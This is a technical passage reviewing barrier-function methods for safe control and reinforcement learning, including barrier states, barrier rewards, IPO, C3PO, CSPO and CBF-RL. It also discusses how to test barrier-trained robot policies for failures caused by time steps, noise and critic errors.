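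In a linear example with an obstacle, Almubarak and colleagues used a textbook method to obtain the control law $u = -4.43x_1 + 8.38x_2 - 5.63z$. It is linear in the three variables but strongly nonlinear in the original two, because $z$ rises steeply near the obstacle. The simulated paths avoided the obstacle, though the proof covers only some neighbourhood of the target.

### What the extra variable changes

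In an optimal control problem, the cost has to penalise $z$. Without this penalty, the exact optimal solution does not depend on $z$, and the system hits any obstacle it would have hit under the plain controller. With the correct starting value, $z$ equals $\beta(x) - \beta_0$ at every moment, so adding $qz^2$ to the original running cost is equivalent to adding $q(\beta(x)-\beta_0)^2$, and the optimal actions are the same.

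Squaring the penalty turns an inverse barrier into an inverse-square one, which makes the total cost of reaching the boundary infinite even without a speed limit. For the cart with cost $x^2 + z^2 + u^2$, the optimal speed is $\sqrt{x^2+z^2}$, which is 0.60 at $x = 0.5$, 4.4 at 0.9 and 49 at 0.99. Near the centre, $z^2$ is about $x^4$, so the penalty barely affects the controller there. A designer could get the same benefits by putting the squared barrier directly into the cost.

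The practical difference is that with $z$ as an input, even a quadratic critic can rise steeply near an obstacle, wherever the obstacle is. It can also rise too steeply. For the cart, the critic $x^2 + \tfrac14z^2$ closely matches the true value function near the centre, but at $x = 0.9$ it gives a speed of 54 instead of 4.4.

The extra dimension does not remove the hole that an obstacle makes in the safe set either, because the pairs $(x,z)$ that can occur lie on a surface with the same hole. Almubarak and colleagues illustrate this with a velocity-controlled robot heading for the origin past a disc of radius 0.5 centred at (2, 0). From almost every starting point, the robot goes round the disc and reaches the origin. If it starts exactly on the line behind the disc, it stops at about $x = 3.03$, where the pull of the target and the push of the barrier cancel.

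An optimal controller can avoid such a standstill by choosing a side, but then its value function has a kink. Almubarak and colleagues prove, under conditions on the dynamics and the cost, that the augmented problem has a smooth value function. The classical results behind the proof apply only near the target, so they do not establish whether the function is smooth on the far side of an obstacle.

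### Learning with barrier states and unknown parameters

In *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States*, Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues (2026) combine a barrier state with approximate dynamic programming for systems of the form

$$\dot x = Y(x)\theta + f(x) + g(x)u$$

The functions $Y$, $f$ and $g$ are known, and $\theta$ is a list of unknown constants with a known bound on its size. According to Satharasi and colleagues, the earlier adaptive method in *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (2025), which also uses barrier states, does not guarantee that the parameter estimates converge to the true values.

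The estimator integrates the dynamics over short windows of recorded data. In each window, the change in $x$ minus the part due to $f$ and $g$ equals a known matrix times $\theta$, which gives linear equations for the unknown constants. The program stores a limited number of windows and replaces one only if the new data make the least well-determined combination of parameters easier to identify. The data need to vary enough only for a finite period, a weaker condition than persistent excitation. The critic, however, still needs simulated states that are varied enough at every moment.

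The proof also assumes that the optimal control problem has a solution and that its value function is smooth over the whole augmented space. This assumption fails for the printed equation for $z$, which lacks the correction term. Because of the conserved quantity described above, any pair $(x,z)$ that starts with the wrong $z$ always stays at least a fixed distance from the target, so its total cost is infinite. Satharasi and colleagues say that they implicitly assume stabilisability and that a designer can add the correction term if stabilisability fails. It always fails without the term, so the term should be part of the method.

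Even with that repair, the theorem is local. The initial state, the parameter errors and the errors in the actor and critic weights must together be small enough, and the designer does not know most of these errors in advance. Safety during learning still depends on how accurate the initial estimates are, as it does when the barrier is in the cost.

The simulation has two state variables and four unknown parameters, with true values of −1, −1, −0.5 and −0.5 and initial estimates of zero. The system starts at (2.5, 4) and must reach the origin without entering a disc of radius 0.5 centred at (1, 2). The critic uses the six quadratic products of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $z$, and trains on 100 fixed points in a square of side 4 around the origin. The starting point and the upper half of the obstacle lie outside that square.

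The input acts only on $x_2$, which makes the right-hand edge of the disc dangerous. At (1.5, 2) the margin falls at a rate of 3.5 whatever the input is, so a system just to the right of that point can avoid the disc only with a very large input. The simulation sets no input limit, but a real actuator would have one.

The learned controller avoided the obstacle and the parameter estimates converged. Satharasi and colleagues report that a method pairing a learned controller with a control barrier function kept a larger distance from the obstacle. The small scale of their barrier probably explains the difference. They use $\beta = 0.01/h$ and give $z^2$ the same weight as $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. At a distance of 0.1 from the obstacle, the barrier state adds about 0.008 to the running cost, while the distance from the target adds at least 2.7. Even at 0.01, the barrier state adds only about 1.

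They conclude that barrier states improve efficiency, stability and learning performance, but they show only one path per method and a plot of the parameter errors, and they don't report total costs. In their introduction, they also criticise barriers in the cost for trading safety against performance. Their own cost involves the same trade-off, since the weight on $z$ and the factor 0.01 together determine how close the controller will go to the obstacle.

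## Using barriers in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning methods can put a barrier in the reward or on the policy's expected total cost. A barrier in the reward depends on the margin $h(x)$ at each step, so it responds when a robot nears a wall. A barrier on the expected total cost depends on how far that cost is below a limit, so a single near miss hardly affects it. The two are easy to confuse because both often use a logarithm.

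Most of the methods below build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural network policies. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more total reward the action brings than the policy's average from that state. It then makes actions with positive advantages more likely, but clips its objective to discourage large policy changes in any one update.

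### A barrier in each step's reward

After every step, the program computes the margin $h(x)$ of the new state $x$ and replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \mu B(x)$. The new state may be outside the safe set, so the barrier must be finite there, which a relaxed formula or a cap can ensure. Suppose the program caps the inverse barrier $1/h$ at 20 and uses a weight $\mu$ of 0.1. The penalty is then 0.2 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at a margin of 0.1, and 2 at every margin below 0.05, including negative ones.

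PPO compares the returns of sampled actions without differentiating the barrier, so a steep barrier helps by making those returns differ. They differ less beyond the cap, because a robot far outside the safe set receives the same penalty of 2 per step whether it moves towards safety or away from it. PPO can still learn that moving back ends the penalty sooner, but only through the critic's estimate of later rewards.

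### When the extra reward changes the best policy

Adding a term to the reward to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

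$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

when the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

provided $\Phi$ is bounded. The sum depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

*Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards* (2015) states the theorem as "if and only if", which is too strong for a single problem. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged, even though the added reward need not come from a potential. The "only if" part means that any other shaping changes the best policy in some problems.

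A barrier can serve as a shaping potential, with $\Phi = -\mu B$. The agent then loses reward when it approaches the boundary and regains it when it retreats. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from a weighted barrier of 0.2 to one of 1 reduces the reward by 0.79, and moving back adds 0.80. This may speed up learning, but if the best policy for the task passes through an obstacle, it will still do so after shaping. The ordinary penalty subtracts 1 for the visit without returning it later, so it can make a different policy optimal, which is what a designer wants when the task reward alone would lead to an unsafe policy.

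If a crash ends the run early at step $T$, the sum keeps a final term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on where the run ended. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes this term.

### Rewarding the control barrier function inequality

Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the control barrier function inequality, $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, and add its two sides to the reward:

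$$r' = r + \dot h + \alpha h$$

The program estimates $\dot h$ from two successive states, so it needs no model of the dynamics. For a state variable that should stay between −1 and 1, the margin can be the quadratic $1 - s^2$ or an exponential that is nearly flat inside the limits and falls steeply outside them. Both stay finite at the boundary. With a steepness of 10, the exponential is about 1 at the centre, 0.63 at $s = 0.9$, 0 at the limit and −1.7 at $s = 1.1$.

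They argue that the term works better than a penalty on position alone because it also depends on velocity. A joint near its upper limit earns more when it moves away from the limit than when it moves towards it. For the exact optimal policy, however, the velocity part makes little difference. With discount rate $\rho$, a bounded margin and no end time, integration by parts gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\left(\dot h + \alpha h\right)dt = -h(x(0)) + (\alpha+\rho)\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}h\,dt$$

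The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so a reward of $(\alpha+\rho)h$, with no velocity term, would have the same best policy. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the designer could add $1.5h$ instead. The velocity term can still help a learner by giving it feedback sooner.

In simulation, the method mainly improved learning speed and energy efficiency. On a simulated humanoid, the exponential version learned 1.56 times faster than the standard reward and used about 49% as much energy for the same kinetic energy. When balancing a pole on a cart, the quadratic version used 59% as much energy as the standard reward, and the exponential version used 79%. Nilaksh and colleagues also trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The policy trained with the barrier reward walked without falling after 2,500 episodes, while the one trained with the standard reward fell during the test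 after 5,000. They did not compare the method with a reward on position alone, so the results do not test the argument about velocity.

The paper also does not report how often joints exceeded their limits. It says in one place that the formulation "inherently satisfies constraints" and in another that it provides no safety guarantee. The second statement is correct, because maximising a sum does not make every term positive. The margin also sums over all the joints. With eight joints and the steepness of 10, seven joints near their centres contribute about 7, which outweighs the −1.7 from one joint that is past its limit.

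### Barrier rewards for legged robots

*A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2024) uses the relaxed logarithmic barrier to shape how a robot moves. It sets lower and upper limits on body height, joint angles, foot clearance, velocity error and other quantities, and adds a barrier reward with a weight of 0.1 for each limit.

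The height of the robot's front joints, for example, should stay between 52 and 66 cm, and the barrier becomes quadratic within 4 cm of either limit. The reward from the two height barriers is −0.53 in the middle of the range, −0.67 at the lower limit, −0.89 at 4 cm below it and −1.43 at 10 cm below it. The robot can therefore lower its body when the terrain requires it and lose only a modest amount of reward.

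This reward is negative even in a perfect posture, so a robot could accumulate less negative reward by falling and ending the run. The program therefore trains one critic on the barrier reward and another on the remaining rewards, which include a penalty for ending early. It rescales the two sets of advantages to the same spread before adding them. Kim and colleagues say that the separate critics stop the policy from ending runs early to avoid the negative reward, and that the rescaling keeps sharp barrier penalties from destabilising training.

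The rescaling also means that the common weight of 0.1 has almost no effect. Doubling it would double all the barrier advantages, and the program would then scale them back down. The balance between safety and performance comes instead from giving the two sets of advantages equal weight. This balance can shift in terms of the original rewards. As the robot learns to satisfy the limits, its barrier advantages become smaller and the program magnifies them more, so the policy is no longer maximising a fixed sum with a fixed $\mu$.

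Training took five hours on one graphics card. The 45 kg robot HOUND climbed a 58 cm step in five out of five attempts, and its successor HOUND2 climbed a 67 cm step as reliably, both without cameras. HOUND also galloped at 4.67 m/s and ran on two legs at 3.6 m/s. In simulation, halving or doubling the distance at which the barriers become quadratic did not noticeably change how well the robot followed velocity commands.

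The comparison policy had neither the barrier reward nor a prescribed gait, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each. Kim and colleagues present the method as a guide to motion style rather than a way to guarantee safety. They widen the limits when a task requires it, for example by allowing the body to pitch more steeply for high steps.

### A barrier on the policy's expected total cost

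Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, apply the barrier to the average over whole runs. IPO stands for Interior-point Policy Optimization. Each policy $\pi$ has an expected total safety cost $J_C(\pi)$, which must stay below a limit $d$. For one constraint, the method maximises

$$L(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\log\left(d - J_C(\pi)\right)$$

where $L$ is PPO's usual objective and $t$ is a constant, not time. The barrier weight $\mu$ is therefore $1/t$. With several constraints, each one adds its own logarithm.

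The difference $d - J_C$ is the slack. Differentiating the barrier with respect to the policy's parameters gives

$$-\frac{1}{t \times \text{slack}}\,\nabla J_C$$

so the update lowers the expected cost with a weight of $1/(t \times \text{slack})$. With $t = 20$, the weight is 0.01 when the slack is 5, 0.1 when it is 0.5, and 1 when it is 0.05. In a Lagrangian method, a separate rule would have to raise and lower this weight during training.

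As with a barrier on the state, at the best policy a small increase in cost would raise the return by as much as it raises the barrier penalty. Suppose $1/t = 0.05$. If each extra unit of allowed cost would raise the return by 0.1, the slack is 0.5 and the policy loses $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ of return, which equals $1/t$. If each extra unit would raise the return by only 0.01, the slack would be 5, but the lost return would still be 0.05.

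Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the loss with $m$ constraints is at most $m/t$ if the optimal policy strictly satisfies all of them. In the proof, they take a policy where the gradient is zero and conclude that it is the best one for a related problem. That step requires a concave objective and convex constraints. It is valid in a finite problem that allows every policy, because return and cost are linear in how often the policy visits each state and action. A neural network can get stuck at a much worse policy where the gradient is also zero, and the bound then does not apply. The bound is also on the loss in PPO's clipped objective, which only approximates the true return.

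Liu and colleagues compared IPO with a Lagrangian method and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which restricts each update to policies predicted to meet the limit. On three simulated tasks, IPO achieved higher average reward and lower average cost than CPO over ten training runs, although CPO converged faster. Reward and cost both rose with $t$, so the researchers could find a good value by repeatedly narrowing a range, but larger values slowed convergence. They also trained policies with two constraints and with random noise in each action's outcome.

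In one test, an agent collected apples among eight bombs and was allowed to hit at most one bomb per run on average. CPO ended near that limit, while IPO averaged about 0.25 hits. IPO's logarithmic term keeps rewarding fewer hits even when the policy is well within its limit. This sacrificed little reward in this test, as both methods earned nearly as much as they did without constraints.

### Starting outside the limit

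The logarithm is undefined when the policy's cost exceeds the limit, so IPO needs a starting policy that already meets the limit, which random policies often don't. In the bomb task, the untrained policy hit about 0.8 bombs per run, which is within the limit of 1 but far above the limit of 0.1 in the main experiment. At the lower limit, the slack is −0.7, and with $t = 20$ the formula would give a weight of −0.07, which would increase the cost. The published algorithm has no step for this case. Kim and colleagues note that teams using IPO on legged robots had to add algorithms to handle it, which is one reason Kim's team chose a relaxed barrier.

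The program estimates the expected cost from a sample of runs, so a policy that meets the limit can appear to break it. Suppose the limit is 25, the true expected cost is 24.5, and individual runs have a standard deviation of 20. An average over 100 runs has a standard error of 2, so the estimate will be above the limit in about four batches out of ten. For the same reason, a policy that breaks the limit will sometimes look acceptable.

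Estimation errors also bias the weight. If the true slack is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half, the weights are 0.2 and 0.067, which average 0.133, a third more than the correct 0.1. The bias grows as the slack shrinks, so a very large $t$ is risky even though it is better according to the theorem.

A limit on the average safety cost also does not constrain individual states. If the safety cost counts only collisions, a robot that passes 1 cm from a wall adds nothing to $J_C$, and the barrier does not train the policy to keep a greater distance until some sampled runs contain collisions. To control the distance itself, a designer needs a barrier in the step reward or a safety cost that becomes positive before contact.

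### Successors that remove the bias

A fixed barrier permanently gives up some return. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, avoid this loss by making the barrier recede as the policy improves. Their earlier algorithm, C-TRPO, takes the barrier out of the objective and uses it to limit the size of each update. If the current policy has slack $b$ and an update would use up a fraction $u$ of it, the barrier adds

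$$-u - \log(1-u)$$

to the measured size of the update. This is 0.19 for half the slack, 1.4 for 90% of it, and infinite for all of it. At $u = 0$ both the value and the slope are zero, so the barrier exerts no pressure on a policy that stays where it is. The policy can therefore approach the limit as closely as the task reward justifies.

C-TRPO requires a lot of computation, and its barrier is undefined when the policy is over the cost limit, so the algorithm must then reduce the cost before it can optimise the task reward. Milosevic and colleagues' newer algorithm, C3PO, replaces the logarithm with a penalty that starts when the predicted cost rises by more than a fraction $w$ of the slack. They use $w = 0.05$. A policy with a slack of 10 can raise its cost without penalty by 0.5 in the first update and 0.475 in the second, and needs 14 updates to use half its slack. When the policy is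 over the limit, the same formula penalises it until the predicted cost is back at the limit, so C3PO does not need to start from a safe policy.

They tested the algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots with safety costs. Each task had a cost limit of 25 and five training runs. The table gives the final reward for six of the tasks, with the cost in brackets. P3O is an earlier penalty method that applies no penalty until the predicted cost exceeds the limit.

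| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | P3O | PPO, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (15.0) | 3,019 (13.2) | 3,122 (21.2) | 5,402 (887) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 (13.3) | 2,841 (12.1) | 3,020 (27.0) | 6,583 (976) |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 (5.0) | 29.5 (20.2) | 0.9 (13.1) | 40.8 (200) |
| PointPush | 4.5 (20.2) | 1.0 (25.3) | 0.7 (14.1) | 0.9 (42.9) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (37.9) | 19.3 (23.3) | 5.7 (17.1) | 26.6 (50.7) |
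| CarButton | 2.3 (53.4) | 1.1 (34.0) | 0.2 (40.9) | 18.2 (378) |

C3PO, C-TRPO and P3O each met the limit on six of the eight tasks. C3PO's cost was about 50% over the limit on PointGoal and more than double the limit on CarButton. Milosevic and colleagues say that C3PO consistently earns more reward than earlier PPO-based penalty methods, but P3O earned slightly more on Ant while also meeting the limit. C3PO's advantage comes mainly from the navigation tasks, where P3O learned almost nothing useful. The comparison did not include IPO.

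Some recent work drops the barrier altogether. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, return to the Lagrangian approach, which adjusts the weight on cost during training. The weight tends to lag behind the violation, so the policy overshoots and oscillates. CSPO adds an immediate correction whenever the cost is over the limit. If the violation is $g$ and its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is $\nabla g$, the weight on cost becomes approximately

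$$\lambda + \frac{\alpha\, g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the usual slowly changing weight and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the violation to remove. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a violation of 10, the correction is 1.25 if the gradient has size 2, but 0.05 if it has size 10. A steep constraint needs a smaller push because each change to the policy alters the cost more.

CSPO's correction is zero whenever the policy is within the limit, so it adds no bias and training does not need to start from a safe policy. But the correction does not increase as the policy approaches the limit, whereas IPO's weight rises before the policy reaches it. Belouadah and colleagues report that on navigation and locomotion tasks, CSPO returned to safety faster and earned more reward within the limit than leading Lagrangian and penalty methods.

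### Filtering actions during training

All these methods learn about danger partly by encountering it. Kushwaha and Biron note that with barrier rewards, violations are most likely during early exploration or when conditions change. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a barrier reward with a safety filter during training, then runs the trained policy without the filter.

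At each training step, the policy proposes a velocity $v$. If it satisfies the control barrier function inequality $\nabla h^\top v \ge -\alpha h$, the simulator executes it. Otherwise the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality, and the simulator executes the result, $v_{\text{safe}}$. Because there is only one linear condition, a short formula gives this change and the program does not have to run a solver in each of its 4,096 parallel simulations. The policy also receives the extra reward

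$$w\left[\min\left(\nabla h^\top v + \alpha h,\ 0\right) + e^{-\|v - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2} - 1\right]$$

The first part measures how much the proposed velocity violates the inequality, and the second measures how much the filter changed that velocity. Suppose an agent 0.2 m from a wall proposes to drive towards it at 1 m/s, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The inequality allows 0.4 m/s, so the filter slows the agent to that speed. The two parts are −0.6 and −0.76. With the weight of 100 used in the navigation tests, the penalty is 136, compared with a reward of 20 per step for driving straight at the goal at full speed. If the agent had proposed 0.4 m/s itself, the penalty would have been zero.

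Unlike Nilaksh and colleagues' reward, this one takes the minimum with zero. That removes the bonus for satisfying the inequality by a margin, so good behaviour in one state can't offset a violation in another.

### What the reward and the filter each contribute

Yang and colleagues trained policies to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles, using the reward alone, the filter alone, or both. They tested each policy in 1,000 new environments.

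| Used in training | Filter used in the test | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and filter | yes | 99.0% |
| Reward and filter | no | 92.7% |
| Reward only | no | 91.9% |
| Filter only | yes | 98.8% |
| Filter only | no | 38.7% |
| Neither | no | 51.4% |

Training with the filter alone and then removing it was worse than never using it, probably because the filter hides the consequences of bad proposals. In the wall example, proposals of 0.5 and 5 m/s both become 0.4 m/s and receive the same task reward, so training doesn't push the policy toward the slower one. There are also no collisions for the policy to learn from. The barrier reward fixes this by penalizing the proposal itself.

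With the filter removed, most of the benefit comes from the reward. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could be due to chance in 1,000 tests. Under random disturbances to the agent's velocity, the difference grew, with rates of 91.7% and 87.6%. That is too large to attribute to the choice of test environments, though repeated training runs might still change it. The filter also made learning faster and prevented violations during training, but removing it from the combined policy raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

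The paper's theorem applies to filtered actions, not to a neural network that acts alone. It shows that, in a simulation with short time steps, a filter derived for continuous time keeps the margin above a slowly shrinking bound, apart from a small error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The theorem also assumes that the margin is smooth, but the navigation tests use the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall as the margin, and the gradient of this distance jumps when a different obstacle or wall becomes nearest.

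Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. For obstacle avoidance, the margin was the distance from the robot to the obstacle, and the filter treated the robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly. A real humanoid has momentum, so the policy had to learn what this model left out from a full physics simulation. For stairs, the margin was the horizontal distance from the moving foot to the next riser, to stop the robot from hitting its toe.

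Without a filter, the policy steered the real robot around obstacles even when the operator's command would have caused a collision. The robot also climbed stairs with 14 cm risers, indoors and outdoors, using only measurements of its own joints and motion. On stairs with 30 cm risers, a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet and stumbled, while the CBF-RL policy climbed up and down. The stair training also included a revised foot-clearance reward and a penalty on foot forces, so the barrier may not account for the whole improvement. The paper reports no success rates for the robot tests and no robot test of the reward-only policy, which was nearly as good in simulation.

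## Testing for the ways a barrier penalty fails

To find out how often a barrier-trained policy fails, and why, the designer has to stop training, run the fixed policy many times from varied starting states, and keep a detailed log. Repeated runs are needed because a single success, such as a humanoid climbing a staircase without stumbling, is only one test.

Raising the barrier weight fixes only some failures, so the tester should first identify the cause. To help with this, the log should contain the state, the action, the margin for each limit, the task cost, each barrier cost and the critic's estimate at every step. In simulation, it should also contain both the true margin and the margin the policy received, at ten or more points within each control step.

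| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Margin falls from positive to negative in one step | Time step too long | Replay the same actions with a finer step |
| Isolated crossings that no action explains | Noise | Compare predicted and actual next states |
| Costs near the boundary exceed the critic's estimates | Poor fit | Compare the two at several margins |
| Violations stop when the policy acts without randomness | Exploration | Run the policy both ways |
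| Negative margin in the first record | Start outside the safe set | Count these runs separately |
| Collision at a positive measured margin | Wrong margin | Measure the distance independently |
| Two small margins, one rising as the other falls | Conflicting barriers | Search for one action that respects both limits |
| Speed near zero, far from the target | Stalling | Compute the total cost of a known detour |
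| Failures only on a new floor or with a new load | Conditions unlike training | Change one condition at a time |

### Time steps that jump the boundary

A robot 0.1 m from a wall drives towards it at 2 m/s, and its program acts every 0.1 seconds. The next recorded margin is −0.1 m. The inverse barrier was 10 at the first record, and the program never evaluated it between the two records, where it goes to infinity. If the wall is a board 5 cm thick and the simulator checks for collisions only once per step, the robot lands 5 cm beyond the board with a positive margin, and the log contains no violation. A fast crossing can have a finite total penalty in continuous time, but with these time steps the penalty is close to zero.

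An optimiser can lower its cost by breaking constraints between the times at which they are checked. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (2024) compares a trajectory that had to satisfy its constraints only at separate points in time with one that had to satisfy them throughout. The first reached a final cost of 5.06 and the second 47.91, but the first broke a lower limit on acceleration between the checks.

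The obvious remedy is a shorter time step. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) cites an earlier aircraft simulation that had to run at 200 steps per second to avoid collisions. The robot above would move 1 cm per step at that rate. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a fast enough sampling rate preserves the control barrier function inequality between samples, provided the input can affect the margin everywhere on the boundary. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on a fast enough rate to extend its discrete-time guarantee to continuous time.

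But short steps make learning harder. As the step shrinks, each action has less effect, so all actions in a state have nearly the same value. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) shows that standard deep Q-learning, which chooses actions by comparing these values, then performs worse. The designer must also adjust the discount factor, so 0.95 per 0.1 seconds becomes 0.9974 per step at 200 steps per second.

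The alternative is to keep the same time step and require a larger margin at each check. If the margin cannot change faster than 2 m/s and is at least 0.1 m at two checks 0.1 seconds apart, it cannot have been negative in between, because the robot would need at least 0.05 seconds to reach the wall and another 0.05 to return. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to patients, who can deteriorate between appointments, in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*. A stricter condition at each appointment keeps the patient within the limits throughout, with high probability. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same for drones, provided each drone stays within a known distance of its planned position. However, a robot that must stay 0.1 m from every obstacle may no longer fit through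 a narrow gap.

Hard constraints have the same weakness if the program checks them only at intervals. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), which describes a safety filter for robots among hidden moving obstacles, states that its implementation does not rule out violations between sampled times. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) gives a stricter condition that guarantees safety at all times.

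### Noise that no weight can remove

Suppose a policy keeps the robot 0.15 m from the boundary, and a Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.05 m shifts the robot at every step. The robot crosses the boundary if a disturbance pushes it more than three standard deviations in that direction, which has a probability of 0.135% at each step. If the policy restores the margin before each step and the disturbances are independent, the probability of at least one crossing in 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.99865^{1000}$, or about 74%.

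| Margin held | Crossing probability per step | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 2.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.15 m | 0.135% | 74% |
| 0.20 m | 0.003% | 3% |
| 0.25 m | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

A larger barrier weight helps as long as it increases the margin, and the table shows how much a few centimetres can matter. But in a corridor 0.3 m wide, no weight can raise the margin above 0.15 m. Counting both walls, a robot in the middle has a 93% chance of touching one within 1,000 steps. A wider corridor makes crossings rarer but can't rule them out, because a Gaussian disturbance can be arbitrarily large. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that a system with unbounded disturbances is certain to leave any bounded set eventually. In an example from *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024), even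 the best action leaves at least a 30% chance of failure at every step.

An infinite barrier also fails if every policy has some chance of crossing it, because every policy then has an infinite expected cost and a careful one scores no better than a reckless one. A finite penalty makes policies comparable again, but it can at best achieve the lowest failure probability available. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) defines a safe policy as one that achieves this minimum. In one of its tests, an agent starts next to lava, and a random action sometimes replaces the one it chose. As these replacements became more frequent, the failure rate rose even though the program learned a larger penalty. Needlessly large penalties slowed learning.

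The designer therefore has to set an acceptable failure probability for a fixed number of steps. Cosner and colleagues prove a bound that helps. If the margin can never exceed $M$, and its expected value after each step is at least $\alpha$ times its present value, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps is at most

$$1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,\alpha^K$$

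where $x_0$ is the starting state. Starting from the largest margin with $\alpha = 0.999$, this gives 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. The condition concerns the average margin, not the margin of the average state. With $h = 1 - x^2$, for example, noise in $x$ lowers the average margin by the variance of the noise.

Before relying on the Gaussian table, the designer should check the next-state prediction errors for rare large values, since real disturbances often produce more of them than a Gaussian does. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) bounds the same kind of probability without assuming a particular distribution. Besides a larger margin, the remedies are better hardware, which costs money, and slower driving, which takes time.

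### Critics that are wrong near the boundary

A policy that avoids the boundary collects little data there, so its critic is likely to be least accurate where the barrier is steepest. The errors also tend to be dangerous, because a program that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated. If ten actions all have a true cost of 1, and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest of the ten estimates averages 0.23.

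*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures this bias in CPO and a Lagrangian method by comparing the critic's estimate with the discounted safety cost averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction in a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic.

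The same comparison works for a critic that includes a barrier. The designer should make it separately for starts at different margins, such as 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, because an average over all visited states mostly reflects the interior of the safe set. The critic's ranking of actions is also worth checking. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that an inaccurate reward critic can be harmless if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas an underestimated safety cost can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. A barrier in the running cost is part of a single total, so the ranking matters here too. A critic that is 5 too low everywhere leaves the best action unchanged, but one that is 5 too low only within 10 cm of a wall attracts the policy to the wall. To test for this, the designer can try several actions from a few states near the boundary, follow the policy afterwards, and check whether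 the realised costs put the actions in the critic's order.

Starting some simulated runs near the boundary supplies the missing data, but doing so on a real machine means real collisions. Gao and colleagues instead store recently visited unsafe states and add a cost to any state that resembles them. This reduced violations at a similar level of reward, but it introduces its own bias, which their program has to keep correcting. Another option is to train several critics and use their average estimate plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so that disagreement among the critics counts as danger. This takes more computation and, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* acknowledges, leaves fewer policies that count as safe.

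### Exploration and unsafe starts

Exploration also adds noise. If a learner varies its velocity command with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s and acts every 0.1 seconds, the robot's position varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 m per step. At a margin of 0.15 m, the robot has the same 74% chance of a violation in 1,000 steps, even if nothing else disturbs it.

Switching the randomness off for deployment removes these violations, but the resulting policy may be fragile. *Viability of Future Actions* cites a textbook example in which an agent walks past a cliff. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action at each later step, learns the shortest route along the edge. SARSA, which evaluates the actions the agent actually takes, including random ones, learns a safer route. Both policies would pass a test without random actions, so the designer should test with and without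 them. Reducing exploration near the boundary prevents some violations during training, but leaves the critic with even less data from that region.

Runs that begin outside the safe set, or in states where a violation can no longer be avoided, should be counted separately. In Squires and colleagues' driving simulation, the program draws the other cars' positions and speeds at random and draws again if the starting state is unsafe. The resulting failure rate applies only to safe starts, which is fair for testing a driving policy but doesn't cover a robot that someone has pushed or switched on right next to a wall. For such cases, the designer can start runs at margins of −0.02 and −0.1 and measure how often and how quickly the policy returns to safety. If it often fails to return, a relaxed barrier may help.

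### Margins that are wrong or in conflict

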